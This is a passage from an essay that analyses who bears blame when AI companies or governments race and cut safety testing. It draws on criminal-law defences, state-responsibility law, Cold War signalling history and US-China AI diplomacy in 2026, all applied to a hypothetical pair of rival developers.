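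The largest difference is that Frank and Bertha both planned a killing, while A only made a mistake. But Alexander also blames people who did not plan a killing. He discusses the hired gunman in the western *Shane*, who taunts a farmer into drawing his gun and then kills him. If the gunman had instead pretended to reach for his own gun, the farmer would have been innocent in drawing. The gunman would then have committed a purposeful killing if he meant the farmer to draw, or a reckless one if he only knew that the farmer might. Bertha would be closer to A if she had sent the letter as a joke, aware that Ben might take it seriously.

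Alexander thinks the original taunt should be treated differently from the pretence. Nobody is entitled to kill a man for insulting him, so the farmer's attack is culpable and the gunman may defend himself. A could similarly reply that B's managers could have kept their long tests and complained to the government instead of endangering the public, and B may well be to blame for that. But A gave B good reason to think that a competitor was rushing to dominate the market, so B's reaction is more like drawing a gun after the pretence than after the taunt.

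Under English law, it also matters whether the response was out of proportion. In *Rashford* (2005), which Jahangir and colleagues discuss, the Court of Appeal held that a man who starts a fight can still plead self-defence if the other person's retaliation goes far beyond what he did. B cut its tests to six months, as A had. If B had abandoned testing altogether, A would have a better claim that it faced a danger it had not brought on itself.

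### Whose side a bystander should take

Kimberly Ferzan, Alexander's co-author, appears to disagree with him about provocateurs. According to Alexander, she doubts that the gunman who taunts the farmer is justified in defending himself, or that Bertha has even an excuse. He replies with a case in which the farmer draws, the gunman's weapon jams, and a bystander has a gun. Alexander thinks the bystander may shoot the farmer, because trying to kill a man over an insult is worse than insulting him. It would be strange if a bystander could defend the gunman but the gunman could not defend himself.

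This argument works less well for someone who frightens an innocent person. *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes* (Christopher, 2011) describes a man who uses a fake gun to make a woman think he is about to kill her. She draws a real gun, and he draws a faster one. On Christopher's reading, Robinson would call the man's shot justified, so a bystander who knew everything would be allowed to shoot the woman but not the man who tricked her. That seems clearly wrong. Christopher concludes that letting the person at fault keep the defence works well for the firebreak, where everyone gains if the field is burned, but badly for self-defence, where nobody gains if the trickster wins.

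Alexander can avoid this result because he would at most excuse Bertha, and outsiders may stop an act that is merely excused. Suppose a regulator could stop only one of the two companies, and their systems were equally dangerous. Alexander prefers the less culpable party, so he would favour stopping A. The regulator could not rightly do that if A's haste were justified. Christopher's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the haste of a company that started a race as justified.

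Christopher also criticises Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz's approach, which judges each act by the plan it belongs to. They compare contrived defences with deterrent threats, in which a person threatens to do something wrong in order to prevent something worse. They think carrying out such a threat can be permissible if the whole plan was good, just as a contrived defence fails because the whole plan was bad. But one act can belong to both kinds of plan. Suppose A announces, "If you cut your tests, we will cut ours." A expects this to deter B, but also hopes that B will take offence and cut its tests, which would give A an excuse to do the same. If B does cut its tests and A follows, A is both carrying out a deterrent threat and using an excuse it contrived. Judging A's act by its plan then gives two opposite answers.

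A company can end up in this position without being very devious. Managers who promise to match any rival's haste may sincerely think the promise will calm things down, and also see that it would be convenient if it didn't. Robinson's approach handles such mixed motives better, as Christopher acknowledges, because we don't have to judge the whole plan good or bad. We can ask what risk A took by making the threat, and what reasons it had for taking it.

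Christopher also objects that the law punishes people for contriving a defence but not for contriving to stay within the law. A woman who gives her enemy a plane ticket hoping the plane will crash commits no crime, even if it does. A woman who manoeuvres her enemy into attacking her, so that she can kill him in self-defence, may be guilty of murder. Christopher finds no satisfactory explanation for this difference. An AI company could similarly lobby to keep safety tests voluntary, so that it breaks no rule and needs no excuse when it cuts them. It would be strange to blame a company for arranging to have an excuse but not for arranging to have no duty to test.

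In his 2017 article, Christopher argues that Robinson's kind of approach fails even on its own terms. Taunting someone and defending yourself are both usually legal, so he asks how together they can amount to a crime. He also finds that the approach would let off people who contrive defences to many kinds of offence, and he therefore prefers to take the defence away. This objection is a serious problem for courts, which can convict people only of offences. It matters less for moral blame, because people can deserve blame for legal acts, which may include cutting voluntary safety tests.

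### When a state helped to cause the emergency

A government that broke an international obligation to race might defend itself under the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Three of the defences in them are relevant here. Article 23 covers force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to comply. Article 24 covers distress, as when a military pilot lands in another country without permission to save the lives of everyone on board. Article 25 covers necessity, in which breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

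Under the articles, a state can't plead force majeure or distress if the situation is "due" to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, and it can't plead necessity if it has "contributed" to the situation. The Commission says in its commentary that it worded the necessity clause more strictly to keep that defence narrow, but that a contribution rules out the plea only if it is substantial and not incidental or peripheral. The commentary also says that a state can still plead force majeure if it contributed unwittingly through something it did in good faith. A government that raced because of an honest mistake about its rival couldn't use this exception, because racing is a choice and the government would therefore have to plead necessity.

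The International Court of Justice considered a state's own contribution in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 and later pleaded necessity, arguing that the dams would have endangered its drinking water and wildlife. The court held that these dangers were too uncertain and distant to amount to a grave and imminent peril. It added that the plea would have failed anyway, because Hungary had helped bring the situation about. Hungary had asked to slow the project down in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989, months before it stopped work.

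The court did not say how large a contribution has to be, and arbitrators have since disagreed about it. During the economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and stopped utility companies from charging in dollars. Foreign investors brought claims under investment treaties, and Argentina pleaded necessity. In *CMS v Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected the plea partly because government policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, even though events abroad had made it worse. A year later, the tribunal in *LG&E v Argentina*, which shared one arbitrator with the *CMS* tribunal, accepted the plea for about seventeen months of the same crisis and said the investors had not proved that Argentina had contributed to it.

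The tribunal in *Enron v Argentina* (2007) also rejected the plea, but in 2010 a review committee annulled that part of its decision. The committee said the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion about the causes of the crisis without deciding what legally counts as a state contributing to one. In *Impregilo v Argentina* (2011), the majority said a state can contribute without intending to, through well-meant but badly designed policies, a standard close to the Colorado rule that would have convicted the camper.

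The Chinese government does not currently appear to be racing to superintelligence, so an American plea would have to cite a danger that does not yet exist. If China did begin to race, the plea would depend on how much American chip controls and talk of winning had contributed. The plea would fail under the reasoning in *CMS* if American policy was one substantial cause among several. The reasoning in *LG&E* would require the other side to prove this, which would be very hard without access to Beijing's private deliberations.

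### A at three levels of fault

How much these disagreements matter to A depends on what its managers were thinking in April, so suppose there are three versions of them.

In one version, A's managers know that B plans eighteen months of tests. They want to release early to please their investors, so they cut their own tests and announce a race, hoping that B will speed up and give them someone to blame. In another, they suspect that they have misread the chip order and realise that shorter tests might frighten B, but they go ahead without phoning to check. In the last version, a reliable newspaper wrongly reports that B has already dropped its tests, and B refuses to comment. A's managers check the report as well as they can and reasonably conclude that a race is already under way, so they can't be the ones starting it.

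| A's fault in April | If A loses the defence | If A keeps the defence and April carries the blame | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provoked B on purpose | A has no excuse in October | A may have an excuse in October, but is to blame for deliberately creating the danger | They agree that A is gravely to blame, but not on whether October adds to it |
| A was reckless about provoking B | A has no excuse in October | A may have an excuse in October, but is to blame for recklessly creating the danger | Usually, unless A does deliberate harm in October |
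| A made a reasonable mistake | A keeps its excuse, unless any substantial contribution is enough to defeat it | A keeps its excuse and is not to blame for April | Yes, except under rules that ignore fault |

When A provokes B on purpose, it doesn't much matter which answer is right. A company that frightened its rival to give itself an excuse deserves severe blame, and Robinson and DeGirolami would both say so.

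In the reckless version, the two answers usually lead to similar blame, because releasing a barely tested system is itself reckless. But suppose that in October A also breaks into B's computers and destroys its work to slow B down. Under the Model Penal Code's duress rule, A would be as guilty of deliberate sabotage as if it had been under no pressure. Robinson would blame A for recklessness at most, and only if its managers had realised in April that a race might drive them to sabotage. That seems fairer to A, since carelessly starting a race is not as bad as planning an attack.

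In the version with the newspaper report, A would lose its excuse only under the rules that ignore fault. Those rules seem too harsh for a single company that did its best with misleading evidence, but they are easier to defend for governments, which could otherwise use almost any honest misreading of a rival to escape their obligations.

Many real developers may fall between the last two versions. They don't plan to provoke anyone, and they don't consider how their haste affects their rivals, although they should. Whether such a developer has a defence depends on which rule applies. Under *Hasan*, it would have no defence of duress. The Model Penal Code would deny it that defence only for wrongs that require no more than negligence. DeGirolami would still allow it to plead necessity if it was merely negligent when it cut its tests.

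Robinson and Alexander also disagree here. Robinson would blame the company for negligence. Alexander measures culpability by the risks a person believes they are creating and their reasons for creating them, so he would not blame managers for a danger that never occurred to them. He would still blame them for any risk to the public that they knew about in April.

Alexander also thinks that results make no difference to culpability, so Bertha is as much to blame if Ben survives as if he dies. On his view, Company C, which made the same mistake as A but whose competitor happened not to react, would be as culpable as A. DeGirolami's rule applies only if the earlier wrong caused the emergency, so it would not apply to C. But C would be no better off, because it would have no real race to plead in its defence.

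All of these distinctions depend on what A's managers knew, and A has most of the evidence. Robinson admits that such problems of proof would often make his approach hard to apply. DeGirolami's presumption has a practical advantage here, because it would make A produce evidence in its favour, such as emails from April showing that it had tried to find out what the chips were for.

A company's public statements sometimes help show that it knew of a risk. Amodei has conceded that a company in Anthropic's position speeds up the field by being ahead, so Anthropic would have difficulty claiming later that this had never occurred to it. But knowingly taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. Anthropic would presumably answer that the risk was worth taking, since a careful company at the front can make the whole field safer.

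## Whether the pressure could have been escaped

The defences of duress and necessity both fail if the person had a reasonable way out. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two young women lied at a criminal trial in Manchester because a gang had threatened to cut them up, and one of its members was watching from the public gallery. The prosecution said they should have gone to the police. The Court of Appeal agreed that people lose the defence if they ignore a reasonable opportunity to escape the threat, but said a jury must consider their age, their circumstances and the risks of taking that opportunity. It quashed the women's convictions. Lord Bingham later thought this too generous, since nobody could have carried out the threat in the courtroom.

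In April, A had an easy way to escape the pressure, because a phone call might have cleared up the confusion about the chips. By October, B really was racing, and a call would only have raised the question of why B should believe A.

A spiral could end if both parties prefer mutual restraint to winning alone and each can convince the other of this. A party that can sincerely offer the pressure to race as an excuse would have that preference.

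### Concessions that an aggressor would refuse

A promise of good intentions isn't convincing if an aggressor would make it too. Kydd, whose earlier model showed how suspicion grows between parties that reason well, argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that even states that deeply mistrust each other can come to cooperate if both are in fact trustworthy. They can reassure each other with costly signals, which are concessions that a security seeker would be willing to make but an aggressor wouldn't.

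Suppose A and B are both racing, which is worth 2 to each. Mutual restraint would be worth 4 to a security seeker but only 2.5 to an aggressor, which would get 5 if it raced alone. A considers placing half its chips under the permanent control of outside inspectors. This would lower A's payoff by 1 through lost business, and by another 3 if A later raced alone, because it would have to race without those chips.

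If B responds by holding back, a security-seeking A gets 4 − 1 = 3, which is better than 2. An aggressive A would get 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 if it then raced, and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 if it kept its word. Both are worse than 2, so an aggressive A would refuse to make the concession. If A does make it, B can infer that A is not aggressive.

The concession works because a party that means to cheat loses the most by making it. If A had instead given away something worth 1 that had no bearing on the race, that would not have been enough, because an aggressor could have done the same and then raced alone for a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4.

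The concession is also a gamble. Suppose A, with half its chips gone, gets 0 if B keeps racing. A should then make the concession only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to respond, and a frightened company is unlikely to be that confident.

### Osgood's small steps and Gorbachev's large ones

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had already suggested how to make the gamble smaller. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that a country announce a series of conciliatory steps and carry out each one on schedule, whether or not its rival had promised anything. It would invite but not require the rival to respond in kind. The early steps would be small and easy to check, and none would weaken the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The country would take larger steps if the rival reciprocated and resist firmly if the rival tried to take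 advantage.

Suppose A divides its concession into ten equal steps. If B ignores the first, A stops and has lost only 0.2. If B's response to the first step reliably predicts how it will treat the other nine, the first step is worth taking even if A thinks there is only a one in six chance that B will respond.

Small steps are less convincing, though. On these figures, each step takes 0.4 off what an aggressor would get by racing alone, so an aggressor could take seven steps, lull B into holding back, and still come out ahead with 2.2. The deception would stop being worthwhile only at the eighth step. Early steps can start an exchange without giving up much, but B would be unwise to relax completely because of them.

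In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. His later concessions were much larger. Under a treaty he signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each let the other's inspectors in. In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and in 1989 he let the region's communist governments fall.

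The West did respond to these. In 1990 the two alliances agreed to limit their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw almost all American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. This exchange was close to what Osgood had in mind.

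Kydd thinks Gorbachev's concessions were big enough to change Western minds. A state planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted those tanks where they were. Supporters of the deterrence model can reply that Gorbachev gave way because the Soviet economy was failing and American pressure had worked. Both explanations can be true, since weakness may explain why he made the concessions and their size explains why people believed him. But the Soviet Union collapsed within weeks of the 1991 exchange, and China's leaders have long treated its fall as a warning, so they may not be encouraged by Gorbachev's example.

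### The danger of exploitation

On the deterrence model, an aggressor learns from a concession that pressure works. Leavy (2026) made this objection in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. There is some evidence that Chinese observers see American overtures this way. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Warnings can also backfire. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried Americans, and said China's model makers "may need to speed up their pace".

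The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after Nixon gave up the American one, which is good historical support for the objection, although the United States lost little by its restraint. A country should be much more cautious about a concession that would leave it helpless if the other side cheated.

A government choosing between firmness and reassurance can look at how its rival behaves. A frightened rival should slow down when it feels safer, while an ambitious one should keep going even when it is comfortably ahead. A frightened rival should also be more willing to accept inspections that would expose cheating, though it might refuse them to protect its secrets. If a rival uses a pause to catch up and then asks for another, that favours firmness. Attending talks is poor evidence on its own, because both kinds of rival have reasons to do it.

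American policy has not clearly tested how China would respond to a concession. The government loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them again in November, so a Chinese official could not tell whether the loosening was a concession, a favour to Nvidia or a mistake.

### Ways out in AI

One way out is for rivals to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. The difficulty is proving that no one is breaking them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the two sides differed only over how many inspections each country would allow on its territory every year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven.

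The United States and the Soviet Union never settled the dispute. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and by August the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers could each detect such tests from outside the other's borders. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which were harder to detect, and both superpowers carried out hundreds more of them.

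An AI agreement could have a similar outcome. It is much easier to detect a very large data centre from outside than to establish what its chips are doing, and a government may fear that foreign inspectors would steal its most valuable software. A limit on the size of data centres might also lead developers to seek faster progress through better algorithms, as the test ban led countries to test underground.

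Kennedy's pledge illustrates another way out, which is to slow down on the condition that the rival does too. In August, when A's safety staff asked for the missing twelve months of tests, A could have offered to restore them one month at a time as long as B did the same. If B had cheated or refused, A would have lost about a month. This approach suits an assurance game, but it requires each company to know what the other is doing. Companies in the same country may also need permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

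The remaining way out, which needs no agreement, is for a company to do safety work that threatens nobody, such as publishing a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Amodei thinks such practices spread through hiring. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this a few times. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable, and it doesn't require competitors to trust Anthropic. But if B cut its tests because it was afraid of losing, this would not give it a reason to restore them.

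### What governments and companies tried in 2026

In May, Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would hold a dialogue about AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. When Xi visited Washington in September, they established the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

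These arrangements commit the governments to very little. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it AI.

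A channel like this could still have prevented the trouble between A and B, because it lets frightened officials ask about an alarming purchase. It is less useful once both sides are racing and know it.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that there was no commitment to slow development. Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but did not define it. Bessent said the leaders had agreed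 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If either country put that into practice, it would restrict how armies use AI, but not how fast anyone develops it.

Other American signals that week were less friendly. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that the United States had also tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would have heard warm words that, like Xi's, required no sacrifice, and seen a new restriction that cost American companies sales.

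Amodei's three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* goes further. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but the other two depend on other companies and on governments.

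Evaluators resemble the chip inspectors in the numerical example, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to fear from them than an honest one. But they don't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes his plan easier for Americans to accept but less reassuring to everyone else. A company in the lead also gives up little by asking everyone to slow down together, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, although Altman and Musk welcomed it.

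In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would give American companies a good way to escape the pressure to race. He also wants to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. These aims are compatible, since Kennedy negotiated with the Soviet Union while deterring it. But Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and Chinese leaders would surely consider the same question before slowing down.

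The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement on 30 November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four guardrails are meant to ensure that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. So far the proposal commits only Britain, which has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and publish proposed standards for discussion. None of the guardrails limits the speed of development, though independent checks would make such a limit easier to enforce later.

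### Pleading "no choice" without having tried

A walker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He could easily have knocked at a warden's hut fifty metres away, but it didn't occur to him. The hut was locked and empty, so he had no other way to survive, and breaking in may have been the right thing to do. But he can't say he broke in because he had no alternative, since he never found out whether he had one.

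A company that never tried to reassure its rival is in a similar position. B might have ignored every approach, in which case A could not have avoided the race. But "we had no choice" is also a claim about why A raced, and A can't honestly make it if it would have raced without checking. Failing to check matters most where checking carried little risk, as in April. It matters less if even one unsuccessful step would have been ruinous, or if A already had good evidence that B would exploit such a step.

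A supporter of racing might answer that reassurance rarely works and that critics can always think of one more thing to try. That is a fair objection to demanding endless patience. *Hudson and Taylor* sensibly suggests asking which opportunities were realistically open, given the risks of taking them. By that standard, a party need not make Gorbachev's concessions before it can cite pressure as an excuse, but it should at least have asked what its rival was doing, offered to match any restraint, and used whatever lead it had to take a reassuring step whose failure it could withstand.

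The American government has now done some of the asking, but it has not publicly offered to slow down if China does too. American officials say that China is well behind. If they are right, the United States can test China's response at less risk than a country that was level or losing. China's government has not made such an offer either, though public evidence suggests it has been racing less and so has less to justify.

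### The cost of ending a race one started

A spiral is harder to stop once it has started, partly because the rival now has a reason for its suspicion. In the example, A's haste raised B's estimate that A was greedy from one half to two thirds. Suppose A now makes a concession that a security seeker would certainly make and a greedy company would make one time in three. In April, this would have lowered B's estimate from one half to one quarter. In October, it lowers it from two thirds to two fifths. If B holds back only when it thinks the chance that A will race is below one third, the concession that would have worked in April fails in October. A would need a second, equally revealing concession to bring the estimate down to about 18 percent.

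A may also have a duty to accept losses that an innocent company could refuse. Suppose a stranger has fallen through the ice on a lake, and whoever pulls him out will probably lose two fingers to frostbite. Many people would say that a passer-by may refuse to help. A man who had carelessly told the stranger the ice was safe would be much harder to excuse. If he had instead measured the ice properly and been unlucky, he would owe less, though perhaps still more than the passer-by.

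What counts as a reasonable way out therefore depends partly on whether the company helped cause the race. A company that had merely been caught up in it might fairly say that losing a tenth of its customers by restoring its tests first is too much to ask. A can't say so as easily, because its own mistake led B to race. If A was careless or worse in April, that fault narrows its excuse in October even under a rule that lets it keep the defence, because more of the ways out count as ones it should have taken.

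This extra duty covers only losses that A itself would suffer, such as lost sales, a lower share price or an embarrassing admission about the chips. If slowing down would probably hand a decisive lead to a company bent on domination, the public would suffer for A's attempt to make amends. The problem is harder for governments, because nearly everything they could concede belongs to citizens who did not start the race. A president can be expected to stop boasting about winning, or to make the first offer and risk looking weak. It is harder to say how much of the country's security he may risk on the chance that China will respond.

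## Who answers for a race that several fears produced

A president asked to take risks to end a race may fairly point out that many other people helped start it. Officials misread a rival, companies and commentators encouraged them, the rival became afraid, and new companies and leaders joined later. If all of them were afraid and none wanted a race, perhaps nobody is to blame.

### Tragedy or failure to learn

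In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), Butterfield wrote that people at war see only the enemy's sins, but that historians often find long afterwards that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them against each other. He did not think either side was innocent, since saints would hardly have fought, but he thought ordinary greed and wilfulness were enough to cause such conflicts, without any special criminal. He applied this even to the First World War. According to the Mises Institute, he rejected the view that Germany alone was to blame and stressed its justified fear of Russia's growing power.

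He is lenient because he thinks people cannot see the fear they cause. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he wrote that "it is never possible for you to realise or remember properly" that a rival cannot see your good intentions. If people really cannot realise this, it would be unfair to blame them for failing to.

Herz was less fatalistic. Nicholas Wheeler explains in *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) that Herz thought adversaries could come to see each other's apparent hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. Herz also didn't think that fear explained every conflict. Booth and Wheeler note in *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis* that Herz attributed Nazi Germany's aggression to ambition.

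Booth and Wheeler are more confident that leaders can learn. They divide the security dilemma into two choices: how to interpret a rival's actions and how to respond. They think leaders can make both choices better with "security dilemma sensibility", their term for the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. Their example is Gorbachev, who began to understand how Soviet forces threatened the West. If he could do this, Butterfield was wrong to call it impossible. Booth and Wheeler do not offer a theory of blame, but their view suggests that leaders are answerable if they never try to see how their conduct looks to a rival.

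Scholars of ethnic conflict often say that the collapse of a government forces each group to arm against the others. Bilgic (2012), in *Towards a new societal security dilemma*, argues that if this were literally true, nobody would be responsible for anything, because nobody could have acted differently. He thinks leaders choose how to pursue safety, and that their choices help create the lawless conditions they later cite as justification.

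Bilgic would also stop trying to sort good intentions from bad ones. When Croatia's government removed Serbs from official posts, one scholar called it a search for security and another called it a threat. Bilgic would instead ask what the leaders thought security required and which alternatives they pushed aside. These questions are useful for A too, because its emails might show whether anyone suggested phoning B, even if they do not reveal what the managers wanted. But intentions still matter to blame, since it is worse to frighten a rival on purpose than to do it by mistake.

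Butterfield's view is least convincing when a rival's reaction was easy to foresee. In early October 1950, before American troops crossed into North Korea, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if they did. Officials in Washington largely took the warning for a bluff, and the troops advanced. China had told these officials what it would do, so they could have foreseen its reaction even if, as Butterfield could argue, they knew they had no plans to invade China and could not feel the fear they were causing.

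Sometimes nobody could reasonably have foreseen the reaction. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. The scientists were not to blame, because they could not have known how the crews would interpret the launch, and Norway had taken the sensible precaution of warning Russia.

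The story of A and B contains both kinds of case. B's chip order frightened A, but B had no reason to expect that an ordinary purchase would start a race. B would be answerable only if it had learned that A was worried and said nothing. A then cut its tests and announced that it was in a race it must not lose. B had given no warning like Zhou's, but A hardly needed one to see that the cuts and the announcement might alarm a competitor.

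Trying to understand a rival can backfire, as it often did in the Chinese and American experiments, and this is a difficulty for Booth and Wheeler. It seems fairer to blame leaders for not trying than for trying and failing. Booth and Wheeler also ask for sympathy for leaders who had little information, little time and terrible risks to weigh. A can't claim much of that sympathy because it had a telephone and faced no deadline.

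When Britain entered the First World War, King George V asked the American ambassador, "what else could we do?" An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that statesmen can always do something else "if they have the sense to see it". That is too harsh on people who looked for an alternative and did not find one. But QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) reasonably objects that treating conflict as a tragedy can become a way of giving up on politics. Leaders who are sure they can't avoid a race have little reason to look for a way out.

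### Whether B's choice breaks the chain

Even if A admits that it was careless, it can say that it cut only its own tests and that B's managers decided to cut theirs. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined this kind of argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else usually breaks the chain of causation, so the person who acted earlier did not cause what followed.

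The House of Lords applied this idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an informed adult who had chosen freely.

Hart and Honoré did not count every choice as free. In 1980 David Pagett fired a shotgun at police officers while holding his pregnant sixteen-year-old former girlfriend, Gail Kinchen, as a shield. The officers fired back and killed her. Pagett argued that the police had caused her death, but in 1983 the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. According to LawTeacher's *R v Pagett*, the court held that the chain of causation is not broken by a reasonable act of self-preservation or by an act done in the course of a legal duty.

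The officers had to react at once, whereas B had weeks to think. But a considered choice can also result from what somebody else did. In 2015 Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over Mark van Dongen, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. Fifteen months later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. According to the National Archives' *Wallace, R v*, the trial judge considered his request and the doctors' actions free and voluntary, and so held that they broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case to a new jury, which convicted Wallace of the acid attack but acquitted her of murder and manslaughter.

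B's choice was deliberate, since its managers had time to discuss it, but it was not fully informed, because they wrongly thought that A wanted to dominate the market and perhaps more. Whether it was free depends mainly on what they feared. If they reasonably believed that A might soon have power over everyone, they acted to protect themselves and others, and the causal chain is probably unbroken. If they were only afraid of losing customers, they made an ordinary business decision, and Hart and Honoré would be more likely to say that B alone caused its haste.

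That would let A off too easily. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to Hart and Honoré that even a free choice need not break the chain of causation if one should have expected that kind of choice. This matters for AI companies because much of the pressure on them is commercial. When Nadella boasted of making Google dance, he was taking credit for something Google had freely chosen to do. Hart and Honoré could partly agree, since they accepted that people can be responsible for giving someone else a reason to act, even without strictly causing the act.

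Feinberg's test seems better suited to A's case, because we look at B's reaction to decide whether A should have taken it into account. But the test needs a limit. A company might publish an honest report on the dangers of its own system, knowing that a competitor would exploit the bad publicity by rushing out a product. The company would not be to blame for the competitor's haste, because publishing the report was not wrong. A's conduct was different because cutting twelve months of tests was dangerous whatever B did.

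### Why blame does not come in shares

Even if B's fear keeps A responsible for B's haste, B can still be to blame, because a choice made in fear can still be a bad one. B's managers might have been afraid enough for A to share responsibility for what they did, but calm enough to have complained to a regulator instead.

The puzzle comes from thinking of blame as a fixed amount that the parties divide between them. If blame worked that way, A's share would fall to half when B joined the race and to a third when another company joined. A could then reduce its blame by frightening more companies into racing, even though this would put the public in more danger.

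Compensation is roughly a fixed sum that wrongdoers divide among themselves. Someone who loses £1 million can recover only £1 million, however many people wronged her, so if one wrongdoer pays more, the others can pay less. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates legal responsibility for a harm from liability, such as having to pay compensation. Two companies can split the compensation, but each is fully responsible for its own decision to cut its tests.

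B's fear may still reduce B's blame, but this does not depend on A taking on some of that blame. If A had kept its long tests and a computer fault had produced convincing evidence that A had cut them, B would have had the same excuse, and there would have been nobody else to blame.

### People who spread the belief

A's managers misread the chip order themselves, but governments and companies often learn about their rivals from other people. Experts who tell a government that a rival is racing know that the government may act on the claim, and they can often check it more easily than the public can. This is reason enough to hold them responsible for taking care. But a society needs warnings about dangers before the evidence is complete, and it would get fewer of them if it blamed everyone who turned out to be wrong.

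Experts can limit their responsibility by showing how much they know. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. It said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium. The evidence was thin, but Roosevelt could judge that for himself. Altman's reported "I've heard things" gave officials nothing to assess. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. He had reason to regret the letter, but much less reason to feel guilty about it, because it had disclosed the evidence for its warning.

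But a commentator who says for years that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, without looking at what it has published, is careless even if he sincerely believes it. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the story moves further from reality as it becomes more fixed. People who keep repeating a claim therefore have to keep checking it.

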